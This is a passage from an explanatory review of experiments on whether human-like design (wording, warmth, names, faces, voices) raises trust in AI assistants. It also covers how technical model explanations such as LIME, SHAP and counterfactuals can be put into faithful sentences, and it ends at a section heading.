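An assistant's wording is easier to change than its face or voice, and the simplest change is probably whether it says "I". Cohn and colleagues tested this in the same experiment as the voice. Half the participants read answers that began "Here's what I found", and the other half read "Here's what the system found". The wording made no difference to how human-like or trustworthy the system seemed overall. With "I", people rated answers about medications as more accurate and less risky to rely on, but rated answers about careers as less accurate and riskier. The researchers suggest that "I" may sound like an expert on medications but like a personal opinion on careers. They also note that participants may have stopped reading the opening because it never changed.

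The effect of a name is harder to assess because experimenters usually add other features along with it, as with Iris and Gloria. Small talk is also harder to assess because Qin and colleagues' review averages its effect with those of 10 other social skills.

The evidence on warmth is better. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot based on Google's Gemini 2.0 that was instructed to show low, medium or high warmth and, separately, low, medium or high competence. The 58 people in this part of the study each had 18 exchanges covering all nine combinations, and rated the chatbot on seven-point scales.

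| Change from lowest to highest level | Effect on trust | Effect on human-likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +0.60 | +1.31 |
| Competence | +2.31 | no significant effect |

Warmth made the chatbot seem more human-like and had a modest effect on trust. Competence affected trust nearly four times as much without making the chatbot seem any more human-like. The comparison depends on how extreme each setting was, and a chatbot told to be incompetent is worse than most assistants people now use. Still, the experiment shows that an assistant can gain much trust by giving better answers in the same tone.

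A second group of 57 people used chatbots with different kinds of empathy. When the chatbot showed that it understood the user's state of mind, trust rose by about half a point. When it seemed to share the user's feelings, people found it more human-like but did not trust it more.

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) found no benefit from warmth. They gave 407 people in the United Kingdom a fictional decision about a flood barrier. Experts had recommended setting aside money for its risks, and participants said whether they approved and how confident they were in the experts. Participants then talked with an assistant based on GPT-5.4 that argued the experts were exaggerating. The assistant always used the same arguments, but the warm version also praised the user's questions ("Great question") and added emojis. For some participants, the assistant explained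 the arguments in terms of their own job or hobby.

People noticed the warmth, but it had no detectable effect on their emotional trust in the assistant or trust in its competence. It didn't affect their decisions either. With each version, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. Warmth alone made the assistant less persuasive. It lowered confidence in the experts by about 7 points (out of 100) less than the neutral version did. Adding the personal explanations to the warm version brought persuasion back to about the neutral level. The scenario had no correct answer and no consequences for participants, so it may not have given them much reason to think about trust. The experiment could also have missed a small effect.

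These two results may fit together. In Kadambi and colleagues' experiment, raising warmth from low to medium helped, but raising it from medium to high brought no reliable gain. Yazan and colleagues' neutral assistant already scored 4.49 out of 7 for warmth, so their warm version added warmth to an assistant that people already found reasonably friendly. A cold assistant may lose some trust, while making an ordinary one warmer does little. Most current assistants are polite and chatty by default, so designers would gain little from more emojis.

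An assistant's manner also seems to make little difference to how its past performance affects people. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues compared a conversational model with bare answers such as "The correct answer is: A". A record of good advice did not significantly increase the conversational model's persuasiveness relative to the bare answers.

### A test of many cues at once

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative experiment on whether wording and small visual cues raise trust. All participants chatted with GPT-4o in their own language and knew it was an AI.

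In the first study, 1,100 people in ten countries talked with the chatbot for four to five minutes about everyday subjects such as food. Nearly 68% found it somewhat or completely human-like. When asked what had made it seem human or not, people most often mentioned the flow of the conversation (32%), whether it understood their point of view (24%) and how fast it replied (23%). Fewer than 0.5% brought up consciousness, although 75% had rated the chatbot as conscious when a questionnaire offered the option. The exact percentages for what people mentioned are uncertain because a language model sorted the answers into categories, and human coders often disagreed about how to sort them.

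These answers helped the researchers design the second study, with 2,400 people in six countries. They varied two sets of cues:

- **Design:** the human-like version had a name (Alex in English) and a human emoji, used informal language, and varied the speed and length of its replies. The machine-like version had a robot emoji and a neutral, consistent style.
- **Sociability:** the human-like version was warm and empathetic, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. The other version kept to facts and tasks.

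Each participant used one of the four combinations, then rated the chatbot and played a trust game with it. In the game, participants had 100 points, worth real money, to keep or hand over.

On a five-point scale of human-likeness, the most human-like version scored 0.386 points higher than the least human-like one (interval 0.251 to 0.522). The design cues alone added 0.204 and the social cues alone 0.181, so the combined effect was about the sum of the two. People also sent more messages to the most human-like version (d = 0.25). The researchers call this engagement, but some of the extra messages may have been replies to the chatbot's follow-up questions.

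There was no such difference in trust. People handed almost exactly the same amount to the most and least human-like versions (d = 0.002). A non-significant result could simply mean that an experiment was too small, so Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any effect above a chosen size. They chose d = 0.20. With about 600 people per version, the standard error of d is √(2 / 600) = 0.058, and the 90% interval that this test uses is:

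0.002 ± 1.645 × 0.058, or about −0.09 to 0.10

The whole interval lies inside ±0.20, so if these human-like cues affected the amount people handed over, the effect was very small. In a separate Bayesian analysis, the data were at least 12 times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one. The cues also did not significantly raise self-reported trust, including trust that the chatbot's information was correct.

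The researchers told participants that the chatbot wanted to maximise its own points, so a friendly manner may have done little to reassure them in the game. But trust also stayed flat on the questionnaire, which makes this objection less serious.

The result is strong evidence against the general claim that a more human-like manner raises trust, but it does not cover voices or animated bodies, because participants only typed. They talked for about four minutes about low-stakes subjects, and someone in distress or in need of medical advice might react differently to warmth. All versions used the same model, which is sociable even when instructed to be factual, so the versions differed less from each other than, say, Gloria did from a silent screen.

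The researchers also excluded about 1,200 people, mostly for failing attention checks, leaving 2,400. People who pay little attention might be more easily influenced by a name or an emoji, in which case the experiment would underestimate the effect among ordinary users. The researchers wrote an analysis plan in advance but, because of an upload problem, did not formally register it before collecting data. Three of the four work for Google, which sells chatbots, and the fourth did the work while at Google Research. They state that the company had no role in the study.

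### Differences between countries

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues argue that the average of zero hides a rise in one country and a fall in another. In Brazil, users reported more trust, engaged more and were more likely to see the chatbot as a friend when it had human-like cues. In Japan, users reported less trust and were less interested in using the chatbot again when it had a human-like design but a factual manner. The researchers suggest that Japanese users may be quicker to notice when a human-like machine seems inauthentic because they are familiar with such machines.

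The evidence for this explanation is weak. The researchers estimated the effects of three versions on six outcomes in six countries, a total of 108 comparisons. If human-like design had no effect anywhere, about five of these would still be significant at the 5% level. Each version had only about 100 users per country, enough to detect an effect of d = 0.40 but not one much smaller. The researchers call these results exploratory and warn against firm conclusions about any one country, but they state plainly in the abstract that design choices that build trust in one country may reduce it in another.

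The abstract also says that human-like design made the chatbot seem more human-like in all the countries. But on the main rating, the most human-like version had a significant effect in Brazil, Germany and the United States, and not in Egypt, India or Japan. If Japanese users did not find the chatbot more human-like, their lower trust is hard to attribute to its human-likeness. They may just have disliked the slang, the emojis or the uneven speed of the replies.

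There is firmer evidence that people's baseline impressions of an assistant differ between countries. In the first study, people in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil rated GPT-4o's human-likeness at an average of 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Some of this gap may come from how people in each country use rating scales. People in countries culturally further from the United States tended to give higher ratings, but with only ten countries the correlation (r = 0.52) was not significant. Boumans and colleagues found no difference in trust in their hospital avatar between viewers in the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States.

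Age may matter too. In *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the test of voice and "I" with 1,530 Americans and found that the youngest adults, aged 18 to 26, differed from older generations. Kadambi and colleagues' results on warmth may therefore not apply to older adults, since their participants averaged 21 years old.

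Researchers would need to repeat the experiment in Brazil and Japan with larger groups to find out whether human-like design has opposite effects in the two countries. Detecting an effect of d = 0.20 within one country takes nearly 400 people for each version of the chatbot, about four times as many as Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had.

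## Why would a human-like manner raise trust?

Names, faces and a friendly manner raised trust in some experiments but not in others. Knowing why the effect occurs might help a designer predict whether these features will raise trust in a new assistant. Psychologists have offered several explanations. More than one could be right, but they lead to different predictions about which users a human-like manner should affect, and when.

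### Social habits applied to machines

The most influential explanation, which Clifford Nass and colleagues called Computers Are Social Actors, is that people treat machines socially out of habit. When a computer does something that normally only people do, such as offering praise, it triggers a social rule that the user has followed thousands of times, such as being polite in return. The user then follows the rule without considering whether it makes sense for a machine.

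In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) reviewed experiments in which people applied gender stereotypes to computers, were polite to them and returned their favours. They argued that seeing the computer as human-like could not explain these results. On this account, a user may trust a friendly assistant much as they would a friendly colleague, even though they know it is software.

Nass and his co-author Byron Reeves thought the habit had evolved. For most of human history only living creatures showed rich social behaviour, so people never needed an automatic way to treat anything else differently. If that is right, a few simple cues should be enough to trigger the habit, and experience with computers should not weaken it.

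The best-known test is about politeness. In 1994, Nass and colleagues had students learn facts about American culture on a computer and take a test on them. The computer then praised its own teaching. Students rated its performance either on the same computer or on an identical one in the next room. People tend to be kinder when they give feedback to someone's face, and the students were kinder when they used the same computer. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment in the Netherlands and found no difference:

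| | Rating on the same computer | Rating on a different computer |
|---|---|---|
| Original (20 people) | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Replication (132 people) | 5.7 | 5.7 |

The original result had a Cohen's d of about 1.6, which is very large for a psychology experiment. In the replication, d was −0.03, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.37 to 0.31 based on the group sizes. Some politeness effect may still exist, but it would be far smaller than the original result.

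Heyselaar proposes that people respond socially only to new kinds of technology. In the early 1990s, even students who used computers every day mostly used them for word processing and email, so a computer that praised itself was a novelty. This could be true, but it is easy to fit to results after the fact. For example, Heyselaar counts a robot in 2016 as new, but a text chatbot in 2003 and robots in 2021 as no longer new. The original experiment, with ten people in each group, may also have greatly overestimated the effect. Or, as Heyselaar acknowledges, the Dutch participants may have assumed that the two computers were connected and been polite on both.

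A failed replication with desktop computers doesn't show whether the theory holds for chatbots, which give far more social cues. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) argues that it should still apply to them because they are still new. Other researchers have revised the theory. According to *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* (2026), people who use such systems often may gradually develop separate habits for dealing with machines. If so, someone who has spent two years correcting a chatbot's mistakes would bring that experience to the next chatbot, even if it greeted them warmly.

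### Does it matter who people think they are talking to?

In a laboratory experiment by Schechtman and others, participants had a typed conversation with a computer that gave scripted replies. Those who believed they were talking to a person in the next room did much more of what people normally do to build a relationship than those who were told their partner was a machine. If people followed social rules without reflection, being told this should have changed little.

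Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, tested the same question with a language model. Students in Germany exchanged typed answers to personal questions, such as what they value most in a friendship, with a partner. Either a person or Google's PaLM 2 model had written the partner's answers in advance. The researchers also told students that their partner was a human or an AI, which was sometimes false. Students then chose one of nine pictures of overlapping circles to show how close they felt to the partner.

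Students who thought their partner was an AI ended up feeling less close to it than those who thought it was human (3.72 against 4.17, about a quarter of a standard deviation). They also wrote shorter answers. But their closeness still rose by 1.03 points during the conversation, compared with 1.21 for the other group, so more than half of the final 0.45-point gap was already there before the personal questions began.

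This fits a weaker version of the theory, in which people respond to what a partner writes even when they know it is a machine, but are also influenced by what they believe about the partner. The partners in the experiment also had a name, an age and a subject of study, so even the "AI" presented itself as a student, which ordinary assistants don't do. The results are also about closeness, which is different from trust. Kleinert and colleagues had planned to measure trust with a trust game, but 47% of participants handed over the maximum, which left too little variation to analyse.

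For trust itself, the broadest comparison is a meta-analysis by Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*. They reviewed 162 studies in which people dealt with either a human or an artificial agent that performed equally well. A negative number means that the agent scored lower than the human:

| Response to the partner | Difference (g) | 95% confidence interval |
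|---|---|---|
| Trust shown in behaviour | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |
| Trust reported in questionnaires | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 |
| Social presence | −0.28 | −0.52 to −0.05 |
| Likeability | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 |
| Competence | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 |
| Generous or helpful behaviour | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 |

The theory fits the findings on trust much better than those on generosity. People shared less with agents than with humans and made less effort to see things from the agents' point of view, so they don't apply every social rule to machines. The similar levels of trust also support the theory less than they seem to. The human and the agent performed equally well, so someone who applied no social rules and judged each partner only by its results would trust them equally too. The agents in these studies also predate generative AI, so people may respond differently to current assistants.

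### Reasoning from what people know best

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) proposed a different explanation, in which people do see human qualities in machines. They start from the knowledge they have most of, which is knowledge of people, and use it to make sense of anything unfamiliar. The theory predicts that they do this more in three situations:

- Something about the object brings humans to mind, such as eyes or a voice.
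- They want to understand or predict what it will do.
- They lack company.

The same assistant should therefore seem more human-like to a lonely user than to one with plenty of friends, and more human-like to a user who is struggling to predict what it will do next. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making sense by making sentient*, found support for the second prediction, since people saw more human qualities in things that behaved unpredictably. Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* describes brain scans that also support it. When people considered such things, the active brain areas were the ones they use to infer what other people are thinking.

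This theory is about when machines seem human-like, so linking it to trust takes a further step. A user who thinks an assistant has a mind might infer that it can plan ahead or notice its own mistakes, and so trust it more. But the unpredictability result shows how that step can fail. An assistant might seem more human-like because it gives different answers to the same question, but it would hardly deserve more trust.

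Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, tested whether human-like language makes people trust a product more. They asked 954 people to choose between pairs of imaginary AI products. One description in each pair used human terms, such as a system that "knows" or "decides", and the other avoided them. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products described in human terms. In the first of the two studies, people did favor products described as thinking, picking them in about 57% of choices on personal trust, where chance would give 50%. But only recommendation systems and personal assistants were described this way in that study, so the advantage may depend on the kind of product.

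*Interactions with Pseudo Sapiens*, a doctoral thesis based on experiments with videos, also casts doubt on this explanation. It suggests that people's trust in an agent depends less on how human it looks or behaves than on how well it performs. Participants also thought that different agents had much the same kind of "mind", whatever the agents looked like.

### Why a correlation with trust can mislead

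Many studies find that people who see an assistant as more human-like also trust it more. *Exploring Interactions Between Trust, Anthropomorphism, and Relationship Development in Voice Assistants* (Seymour and Van Kleek, 2021) found this in a survey of 500 users of assistants such as Alexa. An experiment on financial advice shows why it doesn't follow that making an assistant more human-like would raise trust.

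Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, had 1,256 people ask a chatbot how to invest their savings. The chatbot had a photo of a man or a picture of a computer, the name David or a code such as "bot#156", and a warm, conversational style or a distant, procedural one. Each participant saw one of the eight combinations. Participants then rated how human-like the chatbot was, their cognitive trust in it (confidence in its competence), and their affective trust (which comes from a sense of warmth and care).

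The cues changed perceived human-likeness slightly. On a seven-point scale, the conversational style added 0.29 points and the photo added 0.20, while the name made no difference. The eight designs explained 1.6% of the variation in perceived human-likeness and had no significant effect on cognitive or affective trust. However, people who found the chatbot more human-like trusted it more, with a correlation of 0.39 for cognitive trust and 0.59 for affective trust.

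Reani and colleagues interpret this as a chain in which the cues shape perceived human-likeness, which then increases trust. But at least three different arrangements could produce the same correlation:

1. The chatbot seems human-like → the user trusts it more.
2. The chatbot seems human-like ← the user already likes chatbots → the user trusts it more.
3. The chatbot seems human-like ← the user trusts its advice.

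Making a chatbot seem more human-like can raise trust only in the first case. In the second, this would leave trust unchanged, because both ratings depend on the user's existing attitude. In the third, a user who is impressed by good advice thinks of the chatbot as more like a person.

Random assignment can't distinguish between these cases. The researchers assigned the photo, name and style at random, but they could not assign how human-like each person would find the result. The eight designs accounted for less than 2% of the variation in perceived human-likeness. Reani and colleagues acknowledge that participants' earlier experience with AI may have affected their trust ratings, but they argue that this should be random across the designs. That is a good argument for trusting comparisons between designs, but it doesn't apply to the correlation, which depends mostly on differences between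 people who saw the same design.

Control over a chatbot may be another common cause of perceived human-likeness and trust. Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Flexible*, let 60 people adjust a chatbot's personality with sliders. The participants said it seemed more human-like and that they trusted it more. They also valued the control, which could have raised both ratings by itself.

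The experiment on financial advice doesn't rule out the causal chain either, because its cues were so weak. The published figures allow a rough check for affective trust:

- The conversational style raised perceived human-likeness by 0.29 points.
- Each extra point went with about 0.40 points more affective trust.
- If that link were entirely causal, the style should raise affective trust by 0.29 × 0.40 = 0.12 points.
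- With about 630 people for each style and a standard deviation of 1.15, the standard error of the difference is about 0.065.

An effect of 0.12 is only 1.8 times the standard error, so an experiment of this size would miss it more than half the time. The expected effect on cognitive trust is even smaller. The null result for trust is therefore compatible with a small but real effect. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues put much tighter limits on the effect of human-like cues, which is better evidence against the chain.

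In *The mind in the machine*, their study of a talking car called Iris, Waytz, Heafner and Epley recommended that researchers both vary the human-like cues and measure how human-like people find the result. Reani and colleagues did both, but the cause is still unclear. A more informative experiment would use cues that change perceived human-likeness by at least one point. If trust still didn't change, that would be strong evidence against the idea that perceived human-likeness raises trust.

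### A sense of company and goodwill

A third explanation is social presence, the feeling that someone is there. A face, a greeting or a gesture gives the user this feeling. The user finds it warm and takes the warmth as a sign of goodwill. If this is right, human-like cues should raise trust in an assistant's benevolence more than trust in its ability.

There is good evidence for the first step, that a human-like manner increases social presence. Huo, Li and Lin (2026), in *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust*, showed 536 people in China a video in which an AI presenter gave advice about sleep. One version had a stylised character that stood almost still. The other had a realistic-looking presenter that greeted viewers, spoke to them directly and used its hands. Both gave the same advice and carried an "AI-generated" label. The realistic version clearly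 increased social presence (a standardised effect of 0.475), even though viewers knew the presenter was artificial.

The later steps are less certain. People who felt more presence rated the presenter as more credible, and people who found it more credible trusted the information more. But participants gave all these ratings together, right after the video, so any of them could have influenced the others. The more human-like version was also 28 seconds longer. Huo and colleagues report no significant direct effect of the version on trust, meaning the effect that remains after accounting for presence and credibility. That result doesn't show whether the more human-like presenter raised trust overall.

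The findings on trust partly fit this explanation. In the experiment on financial advice, perceived human-likeness was more closely linked to affective trust than to cognitive trust, and Mao and colleagues found a link with benevolence but not with ability. These findings are also correlations, so they leave the same uncertainty about cause and effect.

Zhou and colleagues' comparison is harder to reconcile with the idea that presence and warmth are a main source of trust. People found agents less present and less likeable than humans, but trusted them only slightly less, if at all. This isn't decisive, because the averages come from partly different sets of studies. But it suggests that people can trust a partner who performs well without finding them especially warm.

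### The halo effect

Warmth could also work through a halo effect, in which a good general impression raises every rating, including those that have nothing to do with goodwill. A user who likes an assistant's voice might rate its arithmetic more highly too. The user needs no reason for this, whereas in the previous explanation warmth gives the user a reason, though a poor one, to believe that the assistant means well.

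A halo should therefore make the same sentence seem more correct, while goodwill alone shouldn't. In Cohn and colleagues' experiment, people rated identical answers as more accurate when they heard them as well as read them, which supports the halo explanation. Mao and colleagues' result is evidence against it, since a halo should have raised ratings of ability as well as benevolence. Neither team set out to test for a halo, and the voice might have raised accuracy ratings by making answers easier to take in.

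A halo is also a problem for questionnaire tests of the other explanations. If a good overall impression raises every answer a little, then presence, credibility and trust will all be correlated, even if none of them causes the others. A halo could therefore produce Huo and colleagues' chain from presence to credibility to trust. Researchers could check by including a question about something the presenter's manner can't affect, such as whether the subtitles contained spelling mistakes. If people who saw the warmer presenter also reported fewer mistakes in identical subtitles, a halo would be the likely reason.

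### Easier to follow

A human-like manner might also raise trust by helping people understand the assistant's explanations. A character that points to part of a picture shows the user where to look, and a conversational sentence may be easier to follow than a table of numbers. Users then see more clearly why the assistant gave its answer, and trust it more because the reasons seem good. Some of Gloria's effect in the Augsburg experiments may have come from this better understanding.

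Better understanding should raise trust when the assistant's reasons are good and lower it when they are bad, whereas presence, goodwill and halo effects should raise trust in a bad assistant as easily as in a good one. Huo and colleagues kept the health advice the same in both versions and didn't test what viewers understood, so we can't tell from their experiment whether understanding played a part.

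An experiment to separate this explanation from the rest would need to vary three things independently. All participants would read the same comments on a picture. For half of them, a character with a name and a face would appear beside the comments. Separately, half would see something pointing to the relevant part of the picture, either the character's hand or, where there was no character, a plain arrow. And half of each group would get an explanation with a flaw that a careful reader could spot. Everyone would then take a short test on the explanation and rate their trust. The explanations make different predictions:

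| | Sound explanation | Flawed explanation |
|---|---|---|
| If understanding raises trust | Pointing improves test scores and raises trust, and an arrow works as well as a hand | Pointing improves test scores and lowers trust |
| If social cues raise trust directly | The character raises trust even when test scores are the same | The character raises trust here too |

The flawed explanation is important because, if all the explanations were sound, a character that taught people something could produce the same trust scores as one that only charmed them.

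### Slower loss of trust after mistakes

All the explanations so far are about how an assistant gains trust. A human-like manner might instead affect how quickly it loses trust after making mistakes. Users could then trust two assistants equally on the first day but quite differently after a week of errors. Most experiments on human-like design last a few minutes and involve no obvious mistakes, so they would not show this difference.

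De Visser and colleagues (2016) tested the idea in three experiments. Participants received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust declined less when the source was more human-like, and the difference was larger when people were more uncertain. When the agents also tried to repair trust as people do, the differences between them largely disappeared. This suggests that how an assistant responds to its mistakes can matter as much as how it looks.

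One plausible reason is that people expect machines to be consistent. They take a machine's error as a sign of a fault that will happen again, but they know that people make occasional mistakes. Seymour and Van Kleek mention earlier research that fits this explanation, in which people who treated their voice assistant more like a person were more satisfied with it even when an interaction failed. But those users may just have liked their assistants more to begin with.

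Slower loss of trust is helpful when a good assistant makes one unusual error, because users don't abandon it too soon. But in de Visser and colleagues' experiments the advice was getting worse, so people who kept trusting the human-like agents had less and less reason to do so.

### When near-human design repels

More human-like design sometimes lowers trust, which none of these explanations predicts by itself. Characters that look almost human can make people uneasy. Researchers call this the uncanny valley, because comfort rises as a character becomes more human-like, drops sharply just before it looks fully human, and then rises again. Reani and colleagues describe an earlier banking experiment in which an agent's appearance affected perceived risk in this uneven way.

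An uncanny valley could partly explain why the effects of human-like design vary so much. One experiment might compare a cartoon with a plain icon, and another a slightly wrong digital face with a cartoon. Both add human-likeness, but they may get opposite results. If there is an uncanny valley, we also couldn't use a linear rise in trust across four versions to predict the effect of a fifth, more realistic one. The explanation based on presence fits an uncanny valley most easily, because an eerie face may create a sense of company without any warmth.

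However, unease doesn't necessarily change what people believe. *Do not fear your robot overlords* describes two experiments in which people watched a video of a crime and then read a witness statement containing false details. A robot that looked human, mechanical or like a blend of the two had supposedly prepared the statement. The robot's appearance didn't affect how much the false details misled people, even when the researchers drew attention to how much participants trusted the robot.

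## How can an assistant put a technical explanation into words?

Gloria's comments on the coloured spectrograms are an example of linguistic explanation, which uses ordinary written or spoken sentences instead of charts or highlighted images. Before an assistant can speak such a sentence, software has to work out which parts of the input mattered, and a designer or another program has to decide which to mention. Each step can lose information or introduce mistakes.

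### From scores to a sentence

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, the method that coloured the spectrograms in the Augsburg experiments. LIME needs no access to a model's inner workings. It makes many copies of one input, each with some parts switched off, runs the model on each copy, and fits a much simpler model to the resulting scores. The simple model usually adds up one weight for each part that is present.

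Of all the simple models it could use, LIME looks for the one that makes this sum as small as possible:

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

f is the original model and g is the simple one. L measures how far apart their scores are. To calculate it, LIME squares the difference between the two scores for each altered copy, multiplies it by π, and adds up the results. π is larger for copies that are closer to the original input. Ω penalizes complexity, for example by limiting how many parts can have a weight. The chosen model should be easy to read and accurate near this one input, but it may be badly wrong about other inputs.

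Suppose someone says "seven" to a speech recogniser, and LIME divides the recording into three sounds, "s", "ev" and "en". The recogniser gives "seven" these scores:

| Recording | Score for "seven" |
|---|---|
| All three sounds | 0.90 |
| Without "s" | 0.80 |
| Without "ev" | 0.30 |
| Without "en" | 0.85 |

Taking away "s" lowers the score by 0.10, taking away "ev" lowers it by 0.60, and taking away "en" lowers it by 0.05. These are the weights. They add up to 0.75, so the simple model needs a base of 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15 to match the score for the full recording:

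score = 0.15 + 0.10 (if "s" is present) + 0.60 (if "ev" is present) + 0.05 (if "en" is present)

This fits all four scores exactly. An assistant might then tell the user, "The system recognised 'seven' mainly from the middle of the word."

The sentence is correct, but "mainly" can describe a wide range of weights. The middle sound has six times the weight of the "s", and many people would also use "mainly" if the weights were 0.40 and 0.25.

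The user also doesn't learn that the simple model can be wrong. With only "en" present, it predicts 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20. If the recogniser's actual score is 0.05, then removing "s" and "ev" together lowers the score by more than the sum of the drops from removing each alone. A model that only adds weights can't represent this while still matching the other four scores.

If LIME includes this fifth score and counts it as much as the others, the best weights become 0.175, 0.675 and 0.0875. If it counts the fifth score a tenth as much, because that copy is further from the original, they are about 0.12, 0.62 and 0.06. So the weights depend on which altered copies LIME uses, and it normally picks them at random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as one source of uncertainty in LIME's explanations. Here "ev" still has by far the largest weight, so the sentence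 would not change. But if two sounds had nearly equal weights, the assistant might name a different one each time it explained the same recording.

Ribeiro and colleagues point out that software can estimate how well the simple model fits and show users the result. When the fit is poor, an assistant could add that its explanation is only approximate.

A short sentence can expose a serious problem. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. Using LIME, they found that for one message the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. If an assistant told users that a message was classified as atheist because of the word "Posting", they could see that something was wrong without being given any numbers.

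### Different methods for different questions

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which is now the dominant method for data in tables, according to *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026). SHAP gives each feature (one item of the input, such as the length of a loan) a value equal to its average contribution to a single prediction over all combinations of the other features. In the "seven" example, SHAP would measure the effect of adding "s" to silence, to "ev" alone, to "en" alone, and to "ev" and "en" together, so it would include combinations that LIME might not sample.

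Three sounds have 8 combinations, but 20 features have more than a million, so software often estimates the values. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) explains that the general-purpose estimate assumes that the features are independent and the model is linear. In loan data, however, a person's income and the amount they ask for are rarely independent.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input, usually the smallest one, that would have led to a different result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, discuss using such explanations to understand a decision, contest it, and alter future decisions. For example, someone whose loan application failed could learn that the bank would have approved the same loan with a 24-month term.

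SHAP values don't show what change would reverse a decision, although a sentence based on them may seem to. In an example from Van den Bulck and colleagues, a language model generated the explanation, for a rejected applicant, that 48 months was much longer than the average of around 18 months among approved applicants. The applicant might well conclude that an 18-month application would succeed, but someone would have to run the decision model on that application to find out.

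| User's question | Method | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts of my application mattered? | LIME or SHAP | "Mainly the length of the loan." |
| What would have led to a yes? | Counterfactual | "The same loan over 24 months." |
| What if I asked for 36 months? | A new run of the model | "The answer would still be no." |

### What people expect an explanation to contain

A good answer also depends on how people normally explain things. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 social science publications and found that AI researchers mostly relied on their own intuitions about this.

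People usually expect one or two causes rather than a complete list, and their biases influence which ones they choose. They also ask for a contrast, so "Why did this happen?" usually means "Why did this happen rather than what I expected?" *Explainable AI* (2017), by Miller and colleagues, adds that a contrast can make explaining easier, because the explainer only has to cover the difference between the two cases.

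Miller also found that probabilities are less satisfying than causes. When Gloria told participants the network's confidence level, they learned something useful about whether to believe the guess, but not why the network had made it. Finally, explanations are part of a conversation, and the speaker adapts them to what the listener seems to know. "The middle of the word" suits someone who has never seen a spectrogram, while an audio engineer might want the frequencies.

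De Graaf and Malle, whose work influenced the Augsburg experiments, argue that people assign human-like traits to artificial agents and so expect these agents to explain themselves in the terms people use for human behaviour (as summarised by Miller). Those terms are largely beliefs, desires and intentions, as in "She went to the fridge because she wanted some milk and thought there was some left."

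*People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this. In the experiment, 54 people explained how vehicles behaved in 14 driving scenarios, and another 382 rated the explanations. People mentioned mental states as often for self-driving cars as for human drivers. Explanations that seemed to refer more to a purpose tended to get better ratings for quality and trustworthiness.

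An explanation by purpose can be accurate for a self-driving car, because the car has a destination, but a speech recogniser only calculates scores. If an assistant said that the recogniser picked "seven" because it wanted to help, the explanation would match what people expect but give them no information about the recording.

Some programs have explicit goals and preferences that an explanation can report. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) describes an agent that fetches coffee from a kitchen and needs a staff card to get in. If asked why it took its own card, the agent can give six reasons, including that Ann, who has a coffee machine, is not in her office, and that it prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If asked why it took its own card instead of a colleague's, it needs only two reasons, that it had its own card and that it prefers using that one. The second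 answer is shorter because it leaves out the reasons that would apply equally to taking the colleague's card.

### Why "seven" and not "eleven"?

The same filter can be applied to the speech recogniser, but with a complication. LIME explains each possible answer separately, so a contrast needs a second set of weights. Suppose the recogniser's score for "eleven" is 0.05 with the full recording, 0.17 without "s", 0.02 without "ev" and 0.05 without "en". Subtracting as before gives:

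| Sound | Weight for "seven" | Weight for "eleven" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "s" | 0.10 | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| "ev" | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.57 |
| "en" | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

Most English speakers would say that "seven" differs from "eleven" because it starts with an "s", since both words contain "ev" and "en". The weights partly match this explanation, because the "s" counts for "seven" and against "eleven". But the "ev" contributes more than twice as much to the lead of "seven" over "eleven".

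Other scores for "eleven" would give the same order. If the recogniser's scores for all words add up to 1, "eleven" can score at most 0.10 with the full recording and 0.20 without the "s". Removing the "s" can then narrow the gap between the words by at most 0.30, while removing the "ev" narrows it by at least 0.50.

An assistant that follows the weights should therefore answer, "The middle of the word did most to put 'seven' ahead of 'eleven', and the 's' at the start helped too." This aims to be a faithful explanation, one that gives what actually produced the output. Mentioning only the "s" would give a plausible explanation, one that sounds right to the listener whether or not it is faithful. The faithful answer may sound less plausible here, because both words have "ev" in the middle. Perhaps the recogniser responds to when the "ev" occurs, but the weights can't show that.

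The right explanation for the recogniser in Augsburg would have been that "eleven" was not among the words it could output, and colouring the spectrogram could not have shown a participant this.

### Three ways to produce the words

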